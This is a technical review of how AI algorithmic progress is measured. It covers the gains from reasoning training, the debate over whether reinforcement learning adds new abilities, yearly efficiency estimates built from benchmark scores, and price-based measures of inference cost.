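The pairing of models is uncertain. Ho and Berg assume that o3 came from GPT-4o, but OpenAI may have started from GPT-4.1. They also assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, because Anthropic described the version without extended thinking as an upgrade of the older model. If Anthropic changed anything else, the CEG includes that effect too. DeepSeek distilled V3 partly from an earlier version of R1, so the baseline for DeepSeek's models already includes some effect of reasoning training.

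Ho and Berg also warn that leaving out other algorithmic progress may make their estimates too low. Newer GPT models had better pre-training methods as well as more compute, and the sigmoid attributes the gains from both to compute. In the example above, suppose the old methods would have reached only 40% at 10²⁵ FLOP, and better methods supplied the other 10 points. Ten times as much compute then doubles the odds instead of tripling them. Going from 50% to 75% would take 38 times as much compute, so the CEG would be 38 instead of 10.

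The estimate also depends on the benchmark. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a CEG four times higher on OTIS Mock AIME than on GPQA Diamond. Of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs of models, about a tenth showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, while scores on most of the others rose by more than five points. Reasoning helped little on GeoBench, which tests whether models can identify where a photograph was taken, or on a creative writing test. Ho and Berg suspect that reasoning helps most where a program can check the answers, since such tasks give a clear training signal. Benchmarks overrepresent these tasks, so the share of real work that gains nothing from reasoning could be well above a tenth.

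### Better training or longer answers

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, which makes it possible to separate the effect of training from that of thinking for longer. Ho and Berg used the CEG from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 without extended thinking as the contribution of training. They divided the CEG with extended thinking by this figure to get the contribution of longer thinking. The two factors were roughly equal, so a total CEG of 10 would be the product of two factors of about 3.2.

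Even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5. Turning extended thinking on multiplied the output by another factor of 10 to 20. Some of the gain attributed to training under this method therefore came from longer answers.

The philosopher Toby Ord corrected for this with the same data. He plotted Claude 3.7's scores against the logarithm of the number of output tokens, which gave nearly straight lines. He then extended each line back to the length of Claude 3.5's answers. The gap between the line and Claude 3.5's score at that length is the gain from training alone. He attributes the rest of the improvement to inference.

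| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ord concludes that most of the benefit of reasoning training comes from using more compute on every answer. On the MATH questions, the longest reasoning chains contained about 30 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5's answers.

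Ord's correction for length is sound, and with it the even split seems to give training too much credit. Dividing the gain into shares at all is harder to defend. As Ord acknowledges, the 28 points on MATH required both longer chains and a model that RL had taught to use them. Separating the two effects would require testing Claude 3.5 with 30 times as many tokens. If it gained nothing from them, removing either the training or the extra tokens would lose all 28 points, and there would be no basis for crediting one more than the other. Wang and colleagues found that models without reasoning training plateau, which suggests that Claude 3.5 would have gained much less than 28 points.

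Results are mixed for newer models that can run with reasoning on or off. In ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra, raising reasoning from none to maximum added 27.5 points in the Standard harness but only about 2 in the harness with OpenAI's own features, so the benefit of longer reasoning depended heavily on the program around the model. These tests can't confirm or refute Ord's shares, because they include no version of Astra without reasoning training.

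Long chains also result partly from how developers set up training. Tang and colleagues found that their first-stage objective gave more weight to longer responses, and that the model kept lengthening its answers even to simple questions it already got right. In a smaller model, doubling the permitted length from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average response but barely improved the reward. They later trained the trillion-parameter model on its shortest correct solutions and switched to an objective that did not favour length. On AIME problems that it and four other recent models all solved, it averaged 6,368 tokens, less than half as many as any of the others. Ord's estimate describes an early reasoning model, and later training can reduce the inference compute needed for the same answers.

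### New abilities or more reliable ones

Yue and colleagues argue that RL mostly makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve. They compared base models with their RL-trained versions on pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its RL-trained version at 128 attempts.

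A test with two problems shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the base model solves the first problem 10% of the time and the second 1% of the time. RL raises the first to 90% but reduces the second to zero. The average score on a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, for an average of 96%, compared with 50% for the RL-trained model.

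In one RL training run by Yue's team, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Base models could solve nearly all the problems that their RL-trained versions could. On the two problems the team checked, the base model also assigned high probability to the RL-trained model's solutions. Distillation, by contrast, raised the share of problems a 7-billion-parameter model solved above its base model's at every number of attempts they tested.

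Other experiments support the view that RL draws on existing abilities. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got right only after RL. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) had a base model write solutions but used the RL-trained model's token where the two models' top choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL. The small percentage doesn't mean that RL taught the model little, because a few decisions can matter a lot in a long argument.

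In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) question Yue's reliance on pass@k, because a base model given hundreds of attempts can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning. When they counted a success only if the chain of thought was also correct, the RL-trained model did better at every number of attempts up to 1,024. However, they relied on another language model to judge the chains, with some manual checks. Yue's team had read chains themselves and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved. They also found the same crossing in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. Lucky answers may therefore explain some of the crossings in mathematics, but probably not all of them.

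Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding only answers will favour correct reasoning, provided that correct chains lead to right answers more often than incorrect ones do. If p is the share of chains that are correct, α is the chance that a correct chain gives the right answer and β is the same chance for an incorrect chain, the average advantage of a correct chain is

(1 − p)(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever α is larger than β and the model still makes mistakes. The result explains why RL can improve reasoning that nobody grades. It doesn't show that the reasoning is new, since a model could satisfy it by choosing sound chains it already wrote occasionally.

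A second reply is that Yue's models had too little RL. Khatri and colleagues write that the ProRL researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks and reported solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL researchers also acknowledged some loss in pass@k. In Tang's trillion-parameter run, pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while single-attempt accuracy kept climbing.

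Cheng and colleagues found that RL on mathematics lowered a model's pass@1024 on AIME 2024 but raised it from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved. Adding programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on a programming test. They also compared the strategies in 16 responses per question from the base and RL-trained models. The RL-trained model used fewer strategies per question on average (2.66, compared with 3.24), but 12.7% of its responses used a strategy that was absent from the base model's 16.

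Wider coverage doesn't prove that a strategy is new, because 16 samples, or even 1,024, can miss a rare one. If the base model uses a working strategy once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 10% chance of using it at least once in 1,024. If RL raises the frequency to one in 100, success within 1,024 attempts becomes almost certain, so pass@1024 rises sharply even though the base model already had the strategy. Cheng and colleagues prove that RL can widen or narrow coverage in this way without adding any strategies.

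The GRPO formula suggests that RL will add nothing on problems the model always gets wrong. If every attempt at a problem fails, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to overcome this with a small amount of distillation. In each of three rounds, they found problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then ran RL. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by half a point. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar dependence on examples. RL extended a model's ability to chain subproblems together if fine-tuning had already introduced short chains,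 but had no effect if the model had only practised the subproblems separately.

The effect of RL also depends on the checkpoint it starts from. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) finds that RL applied directly to a pre-training checkpoint raised both pass@32 and single-attempt accuracy. Its proposed explanation is that models fine-tuned on solutions to the same questions have less left to discover.

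The effects of RL are easier to see in chess because a program can check every move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, then applied RL on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, RL mainly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent, but it also reinforced wrong moves. Since those correct moves were not completely absent before RL, the result still fits the view that RL needs existing behavior to amplify.

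For efficiency metrics, the practical difference between a new ability and a very rare one is the inference compute needed to find it. If a base model solves a problem once in 64 attempts and a checker is available, RL that makes the first attempt succeed cuts the number of samples needed by a factor of up to 64. Without a checker, RL achieves an accuracy that sampling alone could not.

### RL methods with different slopes and ceilings

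RL algorithms differ in efficiency just as pre-training methods do. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing them, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model learning mathematics. They describe each training run with a sigmoid:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate on held-out problems after C GPU-hours of RL, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

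Many popular changes to the algorithm mainly affected B. In one comparison, B was 2.01 with Khatri's preferred loss function and 1.77 with an older one. If the two runs had the same ceiling and midpoint, the older method would need 1.16 times as much compute to reach 90% of the possible gain and 1.36 times as much to reach 99%. The efficiency gain therefore depends on how far training goes.

Other changes raised the ceiling. Calculating the network's final outputs at higher numerical precision increased A from 0.52 to 0.61. The table shows how much compute this would save, assuming both methods start from a pass rate of 20% and have the same midpoint and a B of 1.

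| Target pass rate | Compute with a ceiling of 52% (multiples of C_mid) | Compute with a ceiling of 61% (multiples of C_mid) | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.7 | 0.95 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 15 | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| 51% | 31 | 3.1 | 10 |
| 55% | no amount | 5.8 | undefined |

No amount of RL with the first method reaches 55%, although a larger model might. Khatri's team also tested a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, which outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the RL compute. The effect of higher precision also depended on the rest of the method. Removing higher precision from the final combined recipe made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model.

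Khatri and colleagues measure compute in GPU-hours, which affects what counts as efficient. One of their largest improvements came from letting some machines keep generating responses while others update the weights. This reduces idle time and saves GPU-hours, but a strict FLOP count would not reflect that saving.

Curves fitted to the first half of a run predicted the rest well, up to 100,000 GPU-hours, when tested on held-out problems from the same collection as the training data. Cheng's team extended two of their own runs to almost twice the compute used for fitting. Predictions held up well for mathematics but less well for programming and planning. One run followed a straight line against the logarithm of compute, while the other flattened like a sigmoid. A short run may not show which will happen, because the two curves look nearly the same at first.

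The benefit of RL also depends on pre-training, which is relevant to Forethought's suspicion that its compute-equivalent gain grows with scale. In the chess experiments, each tenfold increase in RL compute added more to the score when the model had seen more games in pre-training. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. For their 20-million-parameter chess model, the best share of total compute to use for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total grew.

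At much larger scale, Tang's trillion-parameter model reached 89% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, while the 104-billion-parameter model reached 72% after 5,200. None of these studies converts the gain into equivalent pre-training compute, and a larger gain in points need not mean a larger CEG if scores also rise faster with pre-training compute. Still, the results give little reason to expect o1's factor of 9 to apply to a much smaller or larger model.

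## Yearly rates of progress estimated from benchmark scores

A yearly rate based on benchmark scores includes gains from reasoning training and longer thinking, which loss-based rates such as the eight-month halving time leave out. But it doesn't separate these gains from others, because the researcher has only each model's score, training compute and release date, and attributes to algorithmic progress any improvement that growth in training compute does not explain.

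*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares estimating AI progress from benchmark scores to how economists estimate productivity. They subtract the contribution of labour and capital from economic growth and call the remainder productivity growth. In AI, the remainder can include a better training algorithm, cleaner data, or a model that writes 10,000 tokens where its predecessor wrote 500.

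### The least compute that reaches a given score

The simpler of the two main methods fixes a score and tracks the least training compute that any model has needed to reach it. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did this for models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), using compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score threshold, he kept only the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute against release date.

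The median estimate across thresholds was that required compute fell 16-fold per year. The mean, using weights that Scher chose by judgement, was 1.76 orders of magnitude per year, or about 60-fold. His overall guess for the coming year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

The slopes vary so much that neither average is very reliable. At a threshold of 50 points, the compute requirement fell about 2-fold a year, but that estimate is based on only two models. At 45 points, it fell 30,000-fold a year. The 45-point line starts with Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold about a week later with far less. A tenfold improvement could not have been developed in a week, so including Grok 3 makes the decline look too steep. However, Grok 3 explains only part of the steep slope, because removing it still leaves a fall of more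 than 3,000-fold a year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies the same method in its appendix, using bands of capability instead of thresholds. The ten bands give yearly gains from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10. The paper also warns about pairs like Grok 4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 came out about a month later and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold reduction were repeated every month for a year, the gain would be 5¹², or about 244 million-fold.

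Estimates also depend on which developers are included. In the data from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro (after correcting for guessing) fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included.

Scher measures what he calls catch-up progress, which is how quickly later developers can cheaply match a capability level that others have already reached. This is the right measure for predicting when an ability will be within reach of developers with small budgets. It is a poor guide to how fast the leading models would improve on a fixed budget, because developers who are catching up can train on the leaders' outputs.

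### Fitting compute, capability and date together

The other method fits an equation to many models at once. This uses more of the data, but the result depends on the form of the equation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* starts by putting models and benchmarks on a common scale:

score = σ(α·(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ keeps scores between 0 and 100%, and a model with C equal to D scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models' scores link the tests they took. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

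They then related capability to training compute F:

C = k·ln F + b

Here k is the capability gained from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation has several sizes trained with the same recipe, so b should be the same within a generation. The average k was 0.168. Among models that advanced the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

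Small differences in k change the estimated yearly factor a lot. Llama 2 alone has a k of 0.20, which gives a factor of about 4. Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which gives about 20, and the researchers could not explain why its k differs. Across the three generations, the confidence intervals run from 1 to 50.

Estimating k from all models together gives a yearly factor of only 2.7. This is probably too low, because newer models tend to have more compute and better methods, so the pooled slope for compute includes some of the benefit of the methods. An ordinary regression on compute and date gives 20, with a 95% interval from 7 to 40. The two causes are hard to separate in this regression too, so its agreement with the higher estimates only weakly supports them.

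On this scale, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and the reasoning model o1, at its high setting, has 2.28. If both models used the same amount of training compute, this difference would correspond to an efficiency gain of e^(0.51/0.168), or about 21-fold, in the equation. That is more than twice the CEG of 9 that Ho and Berg found for o1 on GPQA Diamond. The increase in b does not separate the effect of o1's reasoning training from that of the length of its answers. Every model in the dataset that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

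Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measure capability differently. They use the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. This is the length of software task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. They assume that the horizon is a power of effective compute, so that

growth in efficiency = growth in horizon / γ − growth in training compute

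where all growth rates are logarithmic and γ, about 0.45, is the exponent of the power law. The result is 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37. It includes post-training, but the value of γ comes from only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled every seven months, which amounts to 3.3-fold growth a year. With γ at 0.454, this requires effective compute to grow almost 14-fold a year. If training compute grows fourfold a year, efficiency must improve 3.4-fold to account for the rest. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cites evidence that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024. With nothing else changed, the implied efficiency gain would be about 24-fold a year. Any benefit from longer reasoning or better scaffolds would be part of that gain.

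*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (February 2026) gives a newer estimate that excludes reasoning models. It relates the log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro to training compute, developer and release period for 809 models. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds. At equal compute, the log-odds are 0.692 higher for models released between mid-2024 and early 2025 than for those from the first period, late 2022 to autumn 2023. The efficiency gain shared across developers is therefore 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5-fold. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the yearly gain is roughly 3.5-fold.

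That yearly figure suggests steadier progress than the regression found. The middle period already has an advantage of 0.702, so the estimate shows no further shared gain after it. When only the major developers are included, the total gain is about 2.2-fold and not statistically distinguishable from no gain. These results suggest that efficiency among models without reasoning training improved unevenly, and perhaps slowly, while the field was turning to reasoning.

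Ho offers a simpler comparison in his 2026 review for Epoch AI. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, was trained with about as much compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but scores much higher on MMLU. Using the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among GPT models without reasoning training, he estimates a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year, which compounds to between 32-fold and about 3,000-fold over five years. Because gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, his estimate also combines the effects of better training and longer answers.

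| Source | Basis of the estimate | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI (Scher) | Least compute at fixed scores | 16× median, 60× weighted mean | 2–200× around a guess of 20× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Slope from three Llama generations | 6× | 1–50× |
| The same paper | Regression on compute and date | 20× | 7–40× |
| The same paper | Least compute at fixed capability | 10× median | 2–400× |
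| Whitfill and colleagues | METR time horizons | 3.5× | 2–37× |
| *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* | MMLU-Pro, no reasoning models | about 3.5×, calculated | not given |
| Epoch AI | gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3 on MMLU | 2–5× | not given |

### Equal training compute, twenty times more tokens

Suppose two models of the same size each took 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The older one writes 500 tokens per answer and scores 50%. The newer one, released a year later, writes 10,000 tokens per answer and scores 60%. With the older methods, every tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points, so reaching 60% would take 10²⁵ FLOP. A researcher who knows only the scores, dates and training compute will find a tenfold efficiency gain in one year.

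If the older model also scores 60% when it too writes 10,000 tokens, training has not become more efficient and the tenfold gain is false. If it scores 57%, better training accounts for 3 points, a factor of 2, and the extra tokens account for the remaining factor of 5.

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. If ten times more training compute adds s points to a benchmark score and writing ten times more tokens adds r points, then a model that writes 20 times more tokens inflates the measured gain by a factor of 20^(r/s). Forethought estimates that ten times more inference is worth 3 to 10 times more pre-training, which implies that r/s is between about 0.5 and 1. The false gain would then be 4-fold to 20-fold, as large as most of the yearly rates in the table.

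In practice, the gain may depend on training and tokens jointly, as with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with no unique way to divide it between them. Either way, the newer model isn't equivalent to a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP that answers in 500 tokens. If model size grows with the square root of training compute, the newer model uses about six times as much inference compute per answer as that larger model would.

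Scher checked his results against a real example. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, with thinking turned on, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which had come out seven and a half months earlier. The newer model took about a tenth as much compute to train, which corresponds to an efficiency gain of roughly 40-fold a year. But it cost more to use, because it wrote many more tokens at a similar price per token.

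The "Secret Sauce" study excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because its data did not include the compute they use while reasoning. Scher kept reasoning models at their highest effort setting, arguing that even a long answer costs little compared with what somebody planning serious harm could spend. That argument is reasonable for judging who could obtain a dangerous ability, but weaker for commercial work, where the cost of each answer can determine whether anyone uses the model.

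A rate inflated by longer answers will also fall once answers stop getting longer. In the example above, better training supplied a factor of 2 and extra tokens a factor of 5, so the measured rate was 10. If training improves 2-fold again the next year but answers stay at 10,000 tokens, the measured rate drops to 2, even though training is improving as fast as before.

### Missing compute, distillation and better data

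Estimates of training compute are often incomplete because developers rarely publish how much compute they use for post-training. Suppose an older model had almost no post-training, and a newer one used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. If a researcher counts only pre-training compute, a true fivefold efficiency gain looks tenfold. This can matter for frontier models. An analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes GPT-5's lower training compute relative to GPT-4.5 to OpenAI's focus on post-training a smaller model.

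Omitting the teacher's compute for distilled models also inflates the estimate. Ho's review gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, an apparent 33-fold gain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes known distilled models from its main estimate of about 6-fold a year, and including them lowers it to about 5-fold. The small difference is mildly reassuring, but developers often don't disclose distillation, so the main sample may also contain distilled models.

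Developers can also train for particular benchmarks. The Rosetta Stone paper tested for this by comparing benchmarks on which major AI companies had reported scores with benchmarks on which they had not. Models did 0.12 capability units better on the benchmarks with reported scores. The difference was not statistically significant, and public reporting is only a rough sign that a company trained for a test. But with k at 0.168, an advantage of 0.12 is equivalent to doubling training compute. If the advantage had built up within a single year, removing it would cut that year's gain from about 6-fold to 3-fold.

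The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of the progress comes from better data. Ho, who summarises the argument in his review, finds it plausible because model designs have changed too little to explain the measured rates. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart and are both recognisably Transformers, yet a 10-fold efficiency gain each year would make the second about a million times more efficient.

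Millidge's evidence includes the shift from largely uncurated web text to heavily filtered and synthetic text, much of it aimed at tasks that developers want models to do well. He also points to the effort that goes into data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue, and Ho adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. Millidge also cites Phi, a series of small Microsoft models trained partly on synthetic text. The "Secret Sauce" regression estimates that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers, compared with only 2.3 times for DeepSeek. This result fits Millidge's argument, but a training set that happened to resemble MMLU-Pro could also explain it.

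Ho's reservation is that some studies try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find very fast progress, so better data of those kinds may not explain all of it. If Millidge is right, the measured rate could still describe progress on the benchmarks correctly, but it would be less reliable for forecasting progress on tasks that nobody has built data for.

### How forecasts use the rates

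Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, when all training compute is counted, including post-training. He based this on weighing the published estimates and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". In Epoch AI's list, which runs to September 2026, no title since his February review mentions a new yearly rate.

In many uses, the width of the interval matters more than the central figure. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3- to 60-fold a year. If a dangerous ability currently takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training, the requirement would fall to 10²⁴ in a little over four years at the slower rate and in less than 14 months at the faster one. A regulator who sets a compute threshold would need to revise it much more often at the faster rate.

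Other forecasts multiply efficiency gains by hardware growth. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines annual growth of about 1.5-fold in computation per dollar with 2.5-fold growth in spending, which gives about 4-fold growth in compute. With algorithmic progress included, it reaches what it calls a conservative estimate of 10-fold annual growth in effective compute. Using the 6-fold efficiency gain from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which it also cites, would give about 24-fold.

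Ryan Greenblatt's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a Redwood Research piece he describes as speculative, estimates how effective compute translates into ability. For AI systems that already match top human professionals, he estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute would let a developer run 3 times as many copies at 1.25 times the speed, and also raise their ability by about 1.2 standard deviations within a profession. By this conversion, Ho's interval of 2- to 50-fold a year corresponds to about 0.4 to 2 standard deviations a year, not counting hardware growth.

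As part of his evidence, Greenblatt estimates that o1-preview, o1 and o3 each did about one standard deviation better than the model before it on competitive programming and mathematics. But if a measured efficiency gain comes from longer answers, each task takes more inference compute, so the developer can run fewer copies on the same hardware. In that case, a forecaster can't assume both the full gain in ability and 3 times as many copies.

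Yearly rates also depend on conditions that may change. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. Under OpenAI's spending projections, the model's forecast for agents with a one-month horizon moves from 2029 to 2033. The model assumes that compute rather than research labour limits progress, so it excludes any acceleration driven by automated researchers.

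### Counting the same gain twice

Suppose that in one year better pre-training raises algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, and reasoning training with longer answers raises it another 2-fold. Benchmark scores reflect both, so an estimate based on them gives a 6-fold gain. A forecaster who then multiplies by 2 for inference counts that gain twice and gets 12. If training compute grows 4-fold a year, the forecast for effective compute becomes 48-fold a year instead of 24-fold. After three years, the forecast is 8 times too high.

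A separate factor for post-training gains belongs with a loss-based rate, which does not include them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, informally estimated these gains at 3-fold a year but gave no reasoning. Multiplying this by the roughly 3-fold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues found in pre-training gives 9, close to Ho's current guess of 10. The two figures cover different stages of training, but the total is weakly supported because one of them is an informal estimate. Multiplying Anthropic's figure by the 6-fold rate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives 18 and counts some post-training gains twice. Nobody knows how much of the 6-fold rate comes from those gains, so a forecaster can't simply divide them out.

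Some inference gains can still be added to a benchmark-based rate without counting them twice. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves out the many agent programs built specifically for SWE-bench Verified, a test on real software faults, so its estimate largely excludes gains from those programs. The same gains may overlap with a rate based on METR's time horizons, because METR tests models as agents. Forecasters therefore need to know the scaffold and token budget behind each score. The scores in the Rosetta Stone paper that came from outside sources generally used different scaffolds for different models.

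## Measures that count the cost of inference

A longer chain of thought doesn't increase training compute, but the extra tokens cost money. Price-based measures therefore capture inference methods that training-compute metrics miss. Price per token at fixed quality is the lowest token price among models that reach a given benchmark score. Price per completed task is the token price multiplied by the number of tokens a model uses on the task. Score at a stated budget tracks how the best score changes while spending stays fixed.

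### Cheaper tokens and more expensive answers

Suppose an ordinary model costs $10 per million output tokens and writes 500 tokens per answer, so each answer costs half a cent. A reasoning model released a year later costs $2 per million tokens but writes 10,000 tokens per answer, so each answer costs 2 cents. Although the token price has fallen fivefold, the price of an answer has risen fourfold. The newer model is therefore a worse deal on questions that both models get right. On questions that only the newer model gets right, the prices aren't comparable, because the older model's price doesn't buy a correct answer.

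The price per token can also rise while the cost of reaching a given score falls. Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In April 2025, o4-mini at high reasoning effort needed about 43 million output tokens. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. The cost fell only about threefold because each of the newer model's tokens was nearly three times as expensive.

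Tokens are also an inconsistent unit. According to *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026), the same content takes 1.2 to 1.6 times as many tokens in Malay as in English, and up to 7.65 times as many in Tamil. The cost of producing an output token varies by a factor of 10 to 48, depending on how many requests share the hardware.

The largest published declines in inference cost are measured in token prices. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites a Stanford estimate that the price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024, or more than 280-fold. An early Epoch AI analysis found declines of 10- to 1,000-fold a year. Epoch AI now considers that analysis weak evidence about the cost of a given capability, because it leaves out reasoning models and is probably unusually vulnerable to developers training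 for the benchmarks.

### Removing the effects of chips and competition

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated what it costs to run whole benchmarks. They took token counts from Epoch AI and the lowest token prices from archived pages of the testing company Artificial Analysis, covering April 2024 to November 2025. For each benchmark they fitted

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁·ln(s/(1 − s)) + β₂·t

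where s is the score as a fraction and t is time in years. The price of a fixed score then falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. Their main sample leaves out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price. The table gives the yearly factors from the revised paper, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, adjusted for cheaper chips |
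|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 3.2 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 3.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | too few models | not estimated |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the first column as a 5- to 10-fold yearly fall in price, though the SWE-bench interval is wide enough to include an increase. They use open-weight models to reduce the effect of competition. Anyone can host such a model, so rival hosts should already have pushed its price close to the cost of the hardware, and further price cuts should mostly reflect better technology. They then divide by 1.43 to account for a 30% yearly fall in chip costs. They attribute the remaining fall, about 3-fold a year, to algorithmic progress, which they define broadly to include better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs.

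The adjustment for chips makes little difference. The cited Epoch AI analysis found that performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year, a factor of 1.3, not 1.43. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* now gives a factor of 1.49 since 2023. With either figure, the remainder is between 3.1 and 3.6.

The adjustment for competition is less reliable. Dividing the rate for all models by the rate for open-weight models should isolate the effect of shrinking profit margins, but this gives 1.15 on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 on OTIS Mock AIME. Sellers charge the same token price whichever test a customer runs, so something other than margins must differ between the two samples. The choice of models affects the result even more. When Gundlach and colleagues include every open-weight model, the price of a given GPQA score falls only 1.2-fold a year, a smaller drop than cheaper chips alone would produce. The 3-fold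 figure therefore describes only the open-weight models that offered the best value.

### Record scores and fixed budgets

While the cost of reaching a fixed score fell, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. That range is rough because the paper's regressions on record-setting models include only seven on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other tests. The two trends are compatible. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of inference becoming 10 times cheaper while a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, so the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one.

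Holding the budget fixed shows how much progress remains without extra spending. On GPQA Diamond, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 1.30 a year among the best-value models but by 0.68 at a fixed budget, so about half of the measured progress accompanied higher spending. A model that starts at 50% accuracy would reach 79% after a year at the first rate and 66% at the second. The adjustment is smaller on the other benchmarks, lowering the yearly gain from 2.6 to 2.2 on OTIS Mock AIME and from 1.10 to 0.89 on SWE-bench Verified.

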